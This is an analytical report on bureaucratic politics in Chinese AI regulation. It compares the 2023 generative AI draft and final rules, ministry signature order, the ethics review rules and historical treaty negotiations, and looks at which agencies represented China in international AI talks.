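The labels support this less well than it seems. "Broadening" includes wider coverage and more resources, but also new obligations and stricter requirements. A notice that excused a steel mill from a special electricity price counted as "narrowing". Under these definitions, a tougher testing rule from the CAC and a larger subsidy scheme from MIIT would both count as broadening. The 86 narrowings suggest that policy sometimes loosened or shrank, but the 1,147 broadenings could include much tightening as well. The labels cannot show which ministry favours development and which favours control.

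The collection also consists mostly of local government documents. Only about 22% of its documents come from central bodies, and the central share was under 6% for the AI comparisons. Changes of direction appeared in 9.7% of pairs for national documents and 7.6% for ministries, but only 1.6% for provinces. An overall average would therefore mostly reflect provinces repeating existing policy.

The north-eastern province of Jilin lowers the provincial figure because it supplied more than a quarter of the provincial pairs, and only 0.5% of its pairs showed a change of direction. Without Jilin, the figure would be about 2%. The number of documents a province puts online is a poor measure of its importance to AI policy.

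For disputes between ministries, the way the pairs were formed is a bigger limitation. Many pairs came from the same agency in different years, because unrelated agencies rarely write about the same programme. Such pairs are useful for finding out whether MIIT has changed course, but not for finding out whether MIIT and the CAC contradict each other. The collection is large, but it also excludes classified documents and internal Party material, where disputes are most likely to be recorded.

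Atkinson and O'Bryan collected 3,068 American and Chinese government documents to see how much of the text AI had helped to write. A commercial detector flagged an average of 13% of the text in the CAC's documents from early 2026 and 11% in MOST's. Few independent tests have checked the detector's accuracy in Chinese, so these figures are uncertain.

If the detector's results are roughly right, small differences in wording have become weaker evidence of what an agency thinks. One commentary on the CAC's website praised new measures by 11 departments to help foreigners use digital services in China, and the detector flagged all of it as AI-generated. An analyst who read meaning into its choice of phrases might be interpreting wording that a language model produced.

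The design of the collection could also mislead anyone who reused it to compare ministries. Atkinson and O'Bryan gathered documents from MOST and the CAC separately, so their general set of ministry documents leaves out anything either agency issued alone, to avoid counting the same text twice. In the general set, these two agencies would therefore appear only on texts they had issued with others, and would look unusually cooperative.

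Large collections are probably most useful for establishing what an agency normally says. In the AI inspectorate example, a researcher could take the texts MIIT issued on its own, check their dates, and count how often they mentioned international inspections over many years. If MIIT had discussed inspections regularly and then stopped, the change would deserve an explanation, but an instruction from above would explain it just as well as an objection from MIIT would.

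## What drafts and signatures show about China's domestic AI rules

China's 2023 rules on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content) are probably the best domestic test of whether ministries bargain over AI regulation. The CAC published a strict draft on 11 April 2023. Three months later, it and six other agencies issued a softer final text. Comparing the two clause by clause gives a closer view of one policy than a large collection of documents can.

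Huang, Toner and colleagues translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws, uses China Law Translate's version of the final text in its entry *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Because the translators were different, small differences in wording, such as "secure" in one and "safe" in the other, mean little.

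### What changed between April and July

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the mainland public; exempts organisations that do not offer any |
| Accuracy of outputs | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
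| Training data | Providers ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to increase them |
| Security assessment | Every service open to the public | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Correct it promptly and report it to regulators |
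| Over-reliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No fines of its own; warnings and suspension remain |
| Promotion of development | One general article | Articles on applications, chips, computing power and public data |

The largest change was to require reasonable effort instead of guaranteed results. Sheehan doubted that any developer could meet the draft's standard, because language models are trained on text scraped from millions of websites and sometimes generate false information. The political restrictions hardly changed. The final text still required services to uphold socialist values, and it added bans on content that harms national security or the country's image.

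Some of the loosening is smaller than it looks in the table. In Chinese, the draft's scope clause can also be read as covering only people who developed or used generative AI to serve the public. On that reading, the research exemption mostly clarified the scope. The fine that the final text dropped was at most about $14,000, and companies still faced penalties under other laws. The final text also dropped the requirement that users give their real names, but that clause only applied a duty from the Cybersecurity Law.

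Although the CAC gave up a good deal, the final text was stricter in a few places. It required providers to report illegal content to regulators and gave the CAC an explicit role in getting other bodies to block foreign services that broke Chinese rules.

### Why the text changed

Scholars and companies are the best-documented critics of the draft. According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese researchers held roundtables and published articles suggesting specific changes, while technology companies quietly lobbied for similar ones. Baidu had an obvious interest in the rules because it had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month before the draft came out.

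This pressure best explains the changes to the clauses on accuracy, training data and the three-month deadline, which would have been expensive or impossible to obey. It may also explain the research exemption. The published articles are better evidence than reports of private lobbying, since anyone can compare their proposals with the final text. However, the CAC had asked for comments, and an agency may drop an unworkable requirement because critics persuaded it, not because they forced it to.

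The clause on addiction may also have been limited to minors to bring it closer to what regulators and companies already knew how to do. Chen and Xu trace China's online anti-addiction systems for minors back to 2005.

Pressure from other ministries would explain a different set of changes. The final text adds passages on chips, shared computing power and public data, which are areas that the NDRC, MIIT and MOST work on. It also gives priority to existing rules on news, publishing, film and television, which protects the jurisdiction of the broadcasting regulator, one of the new signatories.

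The CAC also gave up some exclusive authority. The draft let it set further requirements for training data. The final text refers instead to the requirements of "relevant departments in charge", and a new article requires eight kinds of department to regulate generative AI within their own fields. If ministries did bargain over the rules, these clauses are the most likely result. But they concern which departments regulate AI, and do not show that any ministry wanted stricter or looser limits on it.

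Dividing the work among agencies would produce much the same clauses as bargaining between them. A ministry that co-signs at the final stage might naturally contribute a paragraph on its own work. Singer and Sheehan name scholars and companies as critics of the draft, but no ministry. The CAC's new role in blocking foreign services could have been part of a bargain with other agencies, or its drafters may have added it to fill a gap.

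The final text also encourages participation in writing international rules on generative AI. This is weak evidence of support for a treaty, because the clause does not specify whether the rules should be binding and the MFA did not sign the text.

A change in the top leaders' priorities would explain the general direction of the revision. The American restrictions on chip exports in October 2022 and the release of ChatGPT the next month made China's leaders worry about falling behind. Economic growth was only 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The leaders therefore had good reasons to want lighter rules even if no ministry asked for them. These priorities fit the final text's commitment to "tolerant and cautious" regulation and to equal weight for development and security.

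The timing is less convincing, because ChatGPT, the chip restrictions and the poor growth figures all came before April 2023, when the CAC still published a strict draft. The leaders' concerns may have taken several months to affect the CAC's work. The leaders may also have learned from the public criticism what harm the draft would do.

Singer and Sheehan suggest that CAC officials also came to worry less about chatbots, because a forbidden answer reaches one person while a social media post can reach millions. They offer this as a reason for the easing over roughly two years, so it may explain little of the July 2023 revisions.

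Criticism from scholars and companies probably led to the most important technical changes, and worries about growth probably made the CAC more willing to listen. Other ministries may well have written or requested the clauses about their own fields, but there is no good evidence that any of these ministries could have stopped the rule.

### Why the NDRC signed second

The final text lists the seven issuing agencies in this order: the CAC, the NDRC, the Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Radio and Television Administration. Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* gives the same order.

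Singer and Sheehan treat the NDRC's second place as a sign of its growing influence over AI. They write that Chinese officials measure influence partly by signature order and partly by which ministry coordinates implementation, and that these rankings affect budgets and careers. If so, an analyst could learn a lot from the order of signatures, but Singer and Sheehan give no example of an agency gaining money or staff because it signed earlier.

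Protocol is a simpler explanation for the order of the signatures. When the legislature approved a reorganisation in 2018, China's State Council (2018) published a list of its 26 ministries and commissions. The NDRC comes third, followed by education, science and technology, industry and information technology, ethnic affairs and public security. The five ministries that signed after the CAC in 2023 appear in the same order as on this list. A random order would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching it.

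Only the ministries of foreign affairs and defence come before the NDRC on that list, and NPC Observer's chart shows that this was still true after the 2023 reorganisation. If neither ministry signs, the NDRC will normally be listed second among the signatories of any rule that the CAC leads, whether the NDRC's influence is growing or shrinking.

The same pattern appears in later rules. *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) lists the issuers of the labelling rules, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) lists the issuers of a rule on AI services that imitate human interaction. The table also includes three texts on ethics reviews.

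| Text | Issuers, in order |
|---|---|
| Generative AI, July 2023 | CAC, NDRC, Education, MOST, MIIT, Public Security, broadcasting regulator |
| Labelling of AI content, March 2025 | CAC, MIIT, Public Security, broadcasting regulator |
| Human-like AI services, April 2026 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, Public Security, market regulator |
| Ethics reviews in all sciences, September 2023 | MOST, Education, MIIT, Agriculture, Health, three national academies, science association, military science commission |
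| AI ethics reviews, draft, August 2025 | MIIT, CAC, NDRC, MOST, Agriculture, Culture, Health, central bank, financial regulator, Chinese Academy of Sciences, science association |
| AI ethics reviews, final, March 2026 | MIIT, NDRC, Education, MOST, Agriculture, Health, central bank, CAC, Chinese Academy of Sciences, science association |

In each case the agency in charge of the text comes first, and the other ministries follow in their usual order. First place is informative because an agency that leads a rule can move ahead of ministries that normally precede it. Later places are much less informative. The military's science commission signed last in September 2023, probably because it belongs to a separate hierarchy rather than because it was the weakest body on the list. A national standard for official documents, in force since 2012, includes a template for the first page of joint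 documents, so agencies do not design the format each time.

The CAC's drop from second in the draft AI ethics rules to eighth in the final text is a warning against reading too much into the order of agencies, because it may reflect protocol rather than a loss of influence. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation of the draft, gives the CAC's Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The final notice, as reproduced in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026), uses its state name and lists it after the ministries and the central bank, where protocol would put an office that is not a full department of the State Council.

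The changes to the text do not suggest that the CAC lost influence either. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a translation of the final version, shows that reviewers now had to consider privacy. The article on penalties also gained references to the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, all central to the CAC's work. Public comments or a careful lawyer could explain these additions, but an analyst who saw the CAC drop six places would have expected the opposite.

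### What a signature can still show

Which agencies sign a rule can be more useful to know than the order in which they sign. The NDRC did not sign the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, the official term for deepfakes and similar content. It later signed the generative AI rules and the rule on human-like services. Sheehan writes that the NDRC has been the second signatory of key regulations since mid-2023. The labelling rules are an exception, because the NDRC did not sign them.

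Jurisdiction explains some of these signatures. The 2023 text covered computing infrastructure and public data, which were already part of the NDRC's work, while the labelling rules were much narrower. The Ministry of Public Security has an obvious reason to sign rules that mention public security penalties, as does the broadcasting regulator for rules that cover audio and video.

The NDRC's signature on the human-like services rule is harder to explain this way, because an economic planner has no obvious responsibility for companion chatbots. The NDRC may have signed because of its reported coordinating role, or because it was concerned about the rule's effect on a growing industry. The signature is modest evidence that the NDRC has become more involved in AI regulation, and much weaker evidence that it opposed the CAC.

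A signature also does not show how much a ministry contributed. According to Air University, a US Air Force institution, the CAC approved the 2023 text at a meeting before its release. The other six agencies may have rewritten parts of it beforehand, or just checked the clauses that affected them.

### The ethics review rules

Ethics reviews are a clearer case of responsibility moving between ministries. MOST drafted a general policy on the ethics of science and technology, which the Party's Central Committee later issued. In September 2023, MOST and nine other bodies followed it with trial rules on ethics reviews in all fields of research. The Central Science and Technology Commission approved the rules, according to the official notice.

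MIIT led the more specific rules on AI. The ten agencies signed the final version on 20 March 2026, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported its publication on 3 April. Sheehan dates the final version to 2025, but the text from that August was a draft. The rules require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to review it, usually through their own committees. Outside experts must then examine three kinds of higher-risk work, including systems that can influence public opinion and highly autonomous systems used where safety is at stake.

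The final text makes MIIT responsible for AI ethics without taking the issue away from MOST entirely. MOST coordinates ethics supervision across all science and technology, and the two ministries jointly decide which AI projects need a second review by experts. MIIT and other departments interpret the rules, and MOST shares the registration records with them.

One simple explanation for this arrangement is the 2023 reorganisation, which moved some of MOST's duties to MIIT. The leadership could have given AI ethics to MIIT without any contest between the ministries. MIIT may also have asked for the job, and joint control over second reviews could be a compromise. But sharing the decision would have made sense anyway, because MOST already ran the general system and MIIT knew the industry.

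Another clause serves the CAC's interests. It lets projects skip the second review if their ethics are already checked during registration or approval under the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI. This prevents the MIIT-led system from repeating the CAC's checks. The CAC may have insisted on the clause, though companies would also have wanted to avoid two reviews of the same product.

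Comparing the draft with the final version does not show whether the ministries negotiated over this exemption or the division of duties, because the August 2025 draft already contained the exemption and essentially the same division. Any negotiation had mostly finished before the draft was published. The generative AI rules are a better test because they followed the CAC's practice of publishing a draft first and adding signatories later, whereas the draft ethics rules already named eleven agencies.

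MIIT has formal charge of the rules and has since begun to lead their implementation. In May 2026 it launched a pilot programme in provinces that already host national zones for the industrial use of AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### The delayed national AI law

China still had no comprehensive national AI law at the end of 2026, three and a half years after the State Council included one in its legislative plan of 31 May 2023 (Morrison Foerster 2023). Sheehan expected a draft by the end of 2024 and allowed six to eighteen months for revisions, which implied a finished law by mid-2026 at the latest. The NDRC official's promise of November 2026 shows that the project continues, but not that the government has agreed on a text.

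Sheehan expected AI regulation to follow the same path as internet regulation, but more quickly. Chinese ministries issued narrow rules on the internet for years before the legislature built on them in the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. But if narrow rules work well enough, they also make a general law less urgent. The CAC had already responded to chatbots by issuing another rule when it decided that its deep synthesis rules did not deal with them adequately.

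Singer and Sheehan attribute the delay to the push to catch up with American models. That explanation fits the first two years well, but it is less convincing from early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that restored the leaders' confidence. Nearly two years later there was still no law, although the weak economy may have given the leaders a reason to keep waiting.

Disputes among ministries could also have delayed the law. Separate rules allow the CAC to lead on online content and MIIT on AI ethics, but a general law might have to name one agency to lead on all of AI, and several ministries would have a strong reason to care which. However, nearly half of Chinese laws miss their planned dates, and there is no public record of a dispute over this one.

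If an official draft gave each agency the powers it already had and left coordination vague, that would be some evidence that the agencies were still competing for the lead role. A draft that moved the CAC's testing powers to the NDRC would be better evidence of a real change in authority, though the leaders might simply have ordered that change.

### Two accounts of the record

Sheehan explains Chinese AI rules with a four-layer "policy funnel". A change in the world, such as a new technology, first creates a problem. The views of Xi and the Party then define the problem and limit the acceptable answers. Scholars, journalists and companies debate possible solutions, and finally the bureaucracy turns some of them into rules. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan thinks most of the work on AI regulation up to 2023 took place in the last two layers.

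The history of the term "deep synthesis" shows how debate among outsiders can affect a rule. Tencent, a large technology company, promoted the term as a less alarming alternative to "deepfakes", and regulators eventually adopted it. The revision of the generative AI draft also fits the funnel, since scholars proposed changes and the CAC accepted many of them.

Sheehan's account of China's ministries provides less support for bargaining than it may seem to. He describes the ministries as highly competitive, but they compete mainly over whose policies higher levels will adopt, which is competitive persuasion. He also thought the debate over AI was unusually open because ministries and state-owned companies had not yet spent decades defending their positions. The water ministry, by contrast, had long-established positions to defend when it promoted the Three Gorges dam.

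Singer and Sheehan's later account puts more weight on the top leadership. They argue that China's leaders favour growth when they think the country is technologically weak and tighten control when they think it is strong. From 2017 to early 2020 the leaders wanted to catch up, and regulation was light. They then grew more confident and cracked down on technology companies, fining Alibaba $2.8 billion. From late 2022, ChatGPT and the economic slowdown pushed them back towards growth.

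This cycle can explain much of the record without assuming bargaining between agencies. The leaders change their priorities, and the agencies follow. It can even explain why different agencies became prominent at different times. MOST led when the leaders wanted to build an AI industry, the CAC led when they wanted control, and the NDRC rose when they were worried about the economy. An outsider could mistake these changes for victories by one agency over another.

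The cycle is less useful for explaining particular clauses. A general wish for growth does not explain why the anti-addiction clause covers only minors, or why MIIT and MOST jointly choose which projects need a second review. Some of the cycle's timing is also doubtful. Singer and Sheehan treat the labelling rules of March 2025 as an early sign of tighter control after DeepSeek's success. But the CAC had released the draft in September 2024, about four months before the DeepSeek model appeared, so renewed confidence cannot have prompted the rules, though it may have helped to get them finalised.

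The account has also become harder to test since early 2025, because China's leaders are confident about Chinese AI but worried about the economy. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that one of these conditions now favors stricter rules and the other looser ones, so the account could fit either outcome. The two accounts are also not independent, because they share an author and much of the same evidence.

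The two accounts would still lead an analyst to look for different things if governments proposed an AI inspectorate. If the cycle account is right, China's response would depend mainly on how secure its leaders felt about the country's technology and economy, and the MFA's and MIIT's openness to inspections would probably rise or fall at about the same time. If the funnel is the better guide, some detailed terms, such as what inspectors could copy, might appear in papers by experts at CAICT or Tsinghua University before either ministry had commented on them.

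## How Chinese ministries handled earlier binding international commitments

China's domestic AI rules are an imperfect guide to how its ministries would handle an AI treaty, because Beijing can rewrite those rules whenever it likes. The earlier negotiations over World Trade Organization (WTO) membership, the nuclear test ban treaty, and climate change are better guides. Ministries disagreed openly over trade. The military and the foreign ministry (MFA) disagreed over the test ban, though probably more about when China should stop testing than whether it should. Agencies competed to lead on climate while China kept refusing binding limits on its emissions.

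Research on how Chinese ministries handled binding international commitments was still new at the turn of the century. *The Making of Chinese Foreign and Security Policy* (Lampton 2001) collects work by more than a dozen scholars who had done fieldwork in China and elsewhere, including Margaret Pearson on trade and Bates Gill on arms control.

### Joining the World Trade Organization

China applied in 1986 to rejoin the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, and entered the WTO in 2001. Membership meant lower tariffs and more foreign competition, and it was fairly easy to see which ministries would lose. Feng's *The Politics of China's Accession to the World Trade Organization* explains that central ministries had used licences and quotas to control imports of more than 1,000 items, and would have to give up all these powers by 2005. Many ministries also ran state-owned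 companies in their own industries. The State Planning Commission, a forerunner of the NDRC, expected to lose much of its authority over the economy.

Officials at several ministries argued that China should wait to join the WTO until its car, telecommunications, electronics and service companies were stronger. The trade ministry, which led the talks overall, wanted to join because it expected exports to boom, but it ranked no higher than the ministries it had to persuade. It also did not lead on every subject. Feng, citing Pearson, notes that the Ministry of Information Industry, a forerunner of MIIT, led on telecommunications, where it had a monopoly to protect.

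The opponents used something close to the vetoes in the fragmented authoritarianism model. Wu Jichuan, the information industry minister, stayed away from several coordination meetings, and the others could not reach agreement without him. The planning commission effectively withdrew from the coordinating committee because it had not received the rank of vice-chair, and this dispute over status held up decisions on trade.

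A dispute over wool shows how a ministry could influence the terms of China's entry. In 1994 Australia and New Zealand offered to support entry if China would import 180,000 tonnes of wool a year. The trade ministry had authority to offer only 169,000, and officials from the ministry concerned told the chief negotiator, Long Yongtu, that the domestic industry could not survive more. China rejected the offer, although it had imported an average of 220,000 tonnes a year from 1990 to 1993. The exaggerated warning resembles what Lampton saw in disputes over dams, but the account also favours the trade ministry, whose officials were among Feng's sources.

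China's leaders eventually broke the deadlock. In 1998 Premier Zhu Rongji began a reorganisation that cut central ministries and agencies from 40 to 29 and weakened the link between ministries and companies. Feng could not establish whether Zhu did this with the WTO in mind, but it left fewer agencies able to obstruct a deal. In April 1999 Zhu took a generous offer to Washington. President Clinton turned it down, and American trade officials then published the details.

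*Behind China's World Trade Organization agreement with the USA* (Lai 2001) reports that six ministries and a metals bureau demanded to know who had approved the concessions and why nobody had consulted them. Wu reportedly offered to resign (Fewsmith 1999, *China and the WTO*). Opposition grew after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May, and China suspended the talks for four months. The top leaders then decided that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and China reached an agreement with the United States on 15 November.

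Zhu may not have bypassed the ministries. Fewsmith inferred that an enlarged Politburo meeting had approved broad concessions in February, and thought all the major bureaucracies would have been represented there. The ministries may have known about the general decision but not the detailed offers. Feng also describes the complaints about consultation, but cites Lai for them, so Feng's account does not independently confirm Lai's on this point.

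Lai concludes that the ministries opposed to entry delayed the talks without derailing them. They may also have won China better terms. The United States wanted to let foreign investors control Chinese telecommunications companies, but settled for a share of 49% to 50%. China also kept its state monopoly on fertiliser sales. However, Chinese negotiators would probably have resisted these demands even if every ministry had supported entry, so the ministries' opposition cannot fully explain the better terms.

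The ministries had another chance to influence the outcome after the deal. The Washington Post's *Chinese Are Split Over WTO Entry* (2000) describes several agencies protecting themselves within months. For example, the central bank considered severe limits on foreign banks' lending in Chinese currency, and the information ministry told internet start-ups they needed its permission to list shares abroad.

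### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, negotiated between January 1994 and August 1996, bans all nuclear explosions and provides for on-site inspections. Of the three cases, it is the closest to an AI inspectorate because it combines limits on a strategic technology with foreign inspections.

The military and the nuclear weapons scientists stood to lose from the nuclear test ban treaty. According to Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, they argued that China was not technically ready to sign, though they did not oppose the treaty itself. The United States had tested far more and could maintain its warheads without further explosions. If it also built effective missile defences, China might no longer be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

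The MFA replied that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake. It also argued that signing would help create the peaceful conditions China needed for economic growth and would encourage the United States and Russia to disarm. The leaders sided with the MFA. This was competitive persuasion more than bargaining, since the military had no veto. A Chinese diplomat interviewed for Carnegie's *Chinese Reactions to the Indian and Pakistani Tests* said the military could not block arms control because the leaders above both institutions made the final decision.

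An analyst could not always infer a speaker's position on the nuclear test ban from his institution. In 1994 a serving military officer publicly called a test ban inevitable, while in early 1996 Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, called the American demand for a ban on all nuclear explosions "unreasonable".

The dispute seems to have affected the timing. China tested six times between June 1994 and July 1996, more than double its average rate. It also asked for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions and took a hard line on inspections. In June 1996 it announced that it would stop after one more test, and soon afterwards dropped its main objections to the treaty. Gill and Medeiros think the earlier demands probably gave the military more time. That is plausible, but a united leadership that wanted a few more tests would have negotiated much the same way.

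China's basic position probably did not change during the CTBT talks. In October 1993, before the talks began, China promised to work for a treaty by the end of 1996, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from Stanford's CISAC. Gill and Medeiros infer that China's leaders had already decided in principle to sign. At that stage, however, the leaders may have hoped to keep testing until the treaty came into force.

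Later evidence suggests that the military gave up less under a nuclear test ban than outsiders had assumed. In 1999 an American congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs. The Chinese government replied that its own scientists had mastered the design of smaller warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. If so, the leaders could accept a ban more easily. But the government was answering a charge of theft, so it had good reason to emphasise its own achievements.

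The treaty has not come into force. In 1999 Sha Zukang, head of the MFA's arms control department, told the official China Daily that ratification was "only a matter of time", The Independent reported, but China has not ratified it. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly carrying out a test in June 2020, according to Alam and Singh (2026). The accusation does not prove that China broke its commitment. But because the treaty's inspections have never begun, China's signature is weak evidence of how its military would treat inspectors.

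The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires inspections, and it is better evidence on them because China ratified it in 1997. The delegation that signed it for China in 1993 included officials from the chemical industry, health and defence ministries and from the military's General Staff, but their presence is not evidence that they disagreed.

### The climate talks

China seems to have divided the work among agencies when it first prepared for the climate talks. *Domestic Constraints and International Forces* (Yang 2011) describes a coordination group of four agencies. The meteorological agency led the group and assessed the science, the science commission worked on responses, and the environmental agency studied the likely effects of climate change. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs led the delegation abroad.

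That delegation opposed binding targets from 1991. At the Kyoto conference in 1997, it helped defeat a proposal that developing countries should accept binding limits later if rich countries kept their promises. The following year it opposed even voluntary limits. China argued that its emissions per person were low, that rich countries had caused most of the problem and that it needed to grow. Limits would have raised costs for heavy industry and made the job harder for the planners responsible for growth.

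Chinese agencies competed for control of climate policy. *Bureaucratic Land Rush* (Conrad 2010) describes how the small meteorological agency at first kept its lead over the much more powerful Ministry of Foreign Affairs, partly because of its scientific expertise. As climate change became more important, larger agencies grew interested, and bodies as varied as the forestry and civil aviation administrations built up their own expertise. The planning commission took over the lead in the late 1990s, according to C2ES's *China's Strategic Priorities in International Climate Change Negotiations*.

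Conrad argues that the relative power of agencies almost entirely determines the outcome of their bargaining, but his own account of binding commitments is hard to reconcile with this. China's international position stayed almost the same even though the lead agency changed from a weather service to the main economic planning agency and domestic climate policy later changed dramatically. Conrad attributes this firmness to the Party leadership. He describes the Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the "custodian" of a stalemate, so its statements abroad were poor evidence of its own preferences.

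National interest is a simpler explanation. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth describes the theory that countries become less willing to make climate commitments as the cost of cutting emissions rises, though it adds that foreign relations also matter. China's costs were high, so its leaders had reason to refuse such commitments whichever agency was in charge.

China had been suspicious of the Clean Development Mechanism, under which rich countries earn credits by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. It stopped raising its usual objections in 1999, soon after the planning commission took the lead. Yang attributes the change to the money and technology that China had by then begun to see it could gain from the projects. Because of the timing, an analyst could easily mistake the change for a victory for the planners.

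There may have been more serious disagreements that outsiders cannot reconstruct. According to a later interview published by Dialogue Earth, the government was still divided over climate change before the 2009 Copenhagen conference. It is unclear from the remark which agencies disagreed or whether they disagreed about binding limits.

### How the disputes became known

| Dispute | What outsiders could see at the time | Later evidence about the agencies |
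|---|---|---|
| Trade, 1986–1999 | Weak Chinese offers, then open complaints in 1999 | Lai's article in 2001; Feng's interviews in 2002 and book in 2006 |
| Test ban, 1994–1996 | Continued tests and hard bargaining | A weapons physicist's paper in June 1997; Beijing interviews from 1997 to 1999 |
| Climate leadership, 1990s | A steady refusal of binding limits | Conrad's account in 2010 |

Evidence of the trade dispute became public quickly once the dispute reached the top leaders. Fewsmith described the split in the same month as the agreement with the United States, and Chinese officials discussed it with the Washington Post four months later. Less dramatic episodes took much longer to become public. Long Yongtu said publicly in 2001 that poor coordination among ministries was the main reason China failed to conclude the talks in 1994. Feng's account of the wool quota appeared twelve years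 after the event.

Outsiders mainly saw China as reluctant to accept the test ban. Poole (1996), in *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests*, reported from Beijing that negotiators were still looking for a text that China and India would accept. The military's arguments became clearer the following year, when Xiangli Sun, a physicist in the Chinese weapons complex, wrote about them for Stanford. Gill and Medeiros take several of the arguments on both sides from her paper and add their own interviews. CISAC's summary of the negotiations presents a single Chinese position and mentions no internal dispute.

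Outsiders had a similarly simple view of the climate talks. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that China had a poor environmental reputation and that observers thought it had played a negative role at Copenhagen. Their judgement of the country's behaviour could have been correct even if some agencies had wanted a different policy.

Later accounts can also contradict one another, as they do on China's 1988 sale of medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia. A study by John Lewis, Hua Di and Xue Litai reported that the MFA had opposed the sale for diplomatic reasons. Lu Ning, a former MFA official, wrote that the ministry had supported it but worried about the reaction in Washington and Moscow. Gill and Medeiros report both versions without choosing between them. An insider's account may therefore not be enough to establish what a ministry wanted, even years later.

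These delays are not a reliable guide to how long an AI dispute would stay hidden. The table includes only disputes that eventually came out, and researchers had unusual access to officials in the 1990s and early 2000s. The cases do show that a lack of public evidence of a dispute in the first year or two is weak evidence that ministries agree, especially if the issue has not yet reached the top leaders.

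### How far the cases apply to AI

The WTO case applies best to an AI agreement that would clearly harm particular companies or ministries. A wool quota is a specific quantity, so officials could estimate how many farms or factories it would hurt. The harm from an AI inspectorate would be harder to measure, since much of it would come from delays or from foreigners learning secrets. Most leading Chinese AI developers are also private companies, so MIIT would have fewer interests of its own to defend than its predecessor had in telecommunications. An AI treaty that restricted subsidies or chip production would resemble the trade case more closely.

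The military's stake would depend on what inspectors could visit. If inspectors could enter only commercial laboratories, the military might care mainly about companies that also did military work. If they could enter military computing centres, it would have a strong reason to object, as it did to the nuclear test ban. But that case suggests that even a strong military objection may not necessarily block an agreement.

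It also suggests that foreign pressure would matter a great deal. By early 1996 China was the only country still testing nuclear weapons. Japan had suspended grants to China, and Central Asian governments had protested tests near their borders. Gill and Medeiros conclude that China is much less inclined to cooperate on arms control without an international consensus or outside pressure. If the United States had not accepted AI inspections, the MFA could hardly argue that refusing them would isolate China.

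China's political system has become more centralised since 2012, so ministries are less likely to be able to block a commitment for long. Chinese officials told the Washington Post that the lack of a strong leader was a root cause of the split over the WTO, and few people would say that China lacks one under Xi Jinping. The leaders took thirteen years to override the ministries in the trade talks, but Xi could intervene much sooner.

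Climate policy suggests that centralisation has not eliminated the need for agreement. A UK government guide (2019) says that Chinese climate and energy policies rest on consensus among stakeholders, led by one dominant agency. An article in Dialogue Earth cites the researcher Melanie Hart's view that Xi's 2013 summit with President Obama helped the NDRC side with agencies that wanted stricter regulation, against state-owned companies that did not. That dispute was about domestic regulation, but it suggests that a promise to a foreign government can still strengthen one side of an argument in Beijing.

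## Which agencies have spoken for China in international AI talks

In the talks on trade and the nuclear test ban, the same ministry usually led for China throughout. No agency has regularly led for China on AI. Since late 2023, a vice-minister of science, a department of the foreign ministry (MFA) and two vice-premiers have all represented it at various meetings. Most of these changes have ordinary explanations, such as how senior a guest the host invited or whom the other government sent, though an analyst who expects rivalry could read each one as one agency's victory over another.

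| Date | Occasion | Who represented China | Host or other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi Jinping | None |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology | British government |
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | MFA, with MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | US National Security Council, State Department and Commerce Department |
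| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Zhang Guoqing, vice-premier | French government |
| July 2026 | Founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai | Wang Yi, foreign minister | 28 other countries |
| July 2026 | Action plan on AI ethics, Shanghai | MIIT and unnamed partners | None |
| September 2026 | Talks in New York | He Lifeng, vice-premier | Scott Bessent, US treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, US trade representative |
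| September 2026 | State visit to Washington | Xi Jinping | Donald Trump |
| November 2026 | Summit in Shenzhen | Xi Jinping; no known list of AI delegates | Donald Trump |

### The governance initiative and the British summit

Xi himself announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative favours testing AI systems according to how risky they are and keeping them under human control. It objects to countries using a technological lead to hold others back. It also supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, but does not commit China to obeying one.

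The text cannot be attributed to a single agency. Sheehan thinks some of its language goes back to principles that expert committees under the science ministry (MOST) had published years earlier. The MFA has since promoted the text abroad. Its wording is therefore poor evidence of what either ministry wanted.

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, Wu Zhaohui went to Britain for the AI Safety Summit. He told the other delegates that countries of any size have equal rights to develop and use AI. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to work together to identify the risks of advanced AI.

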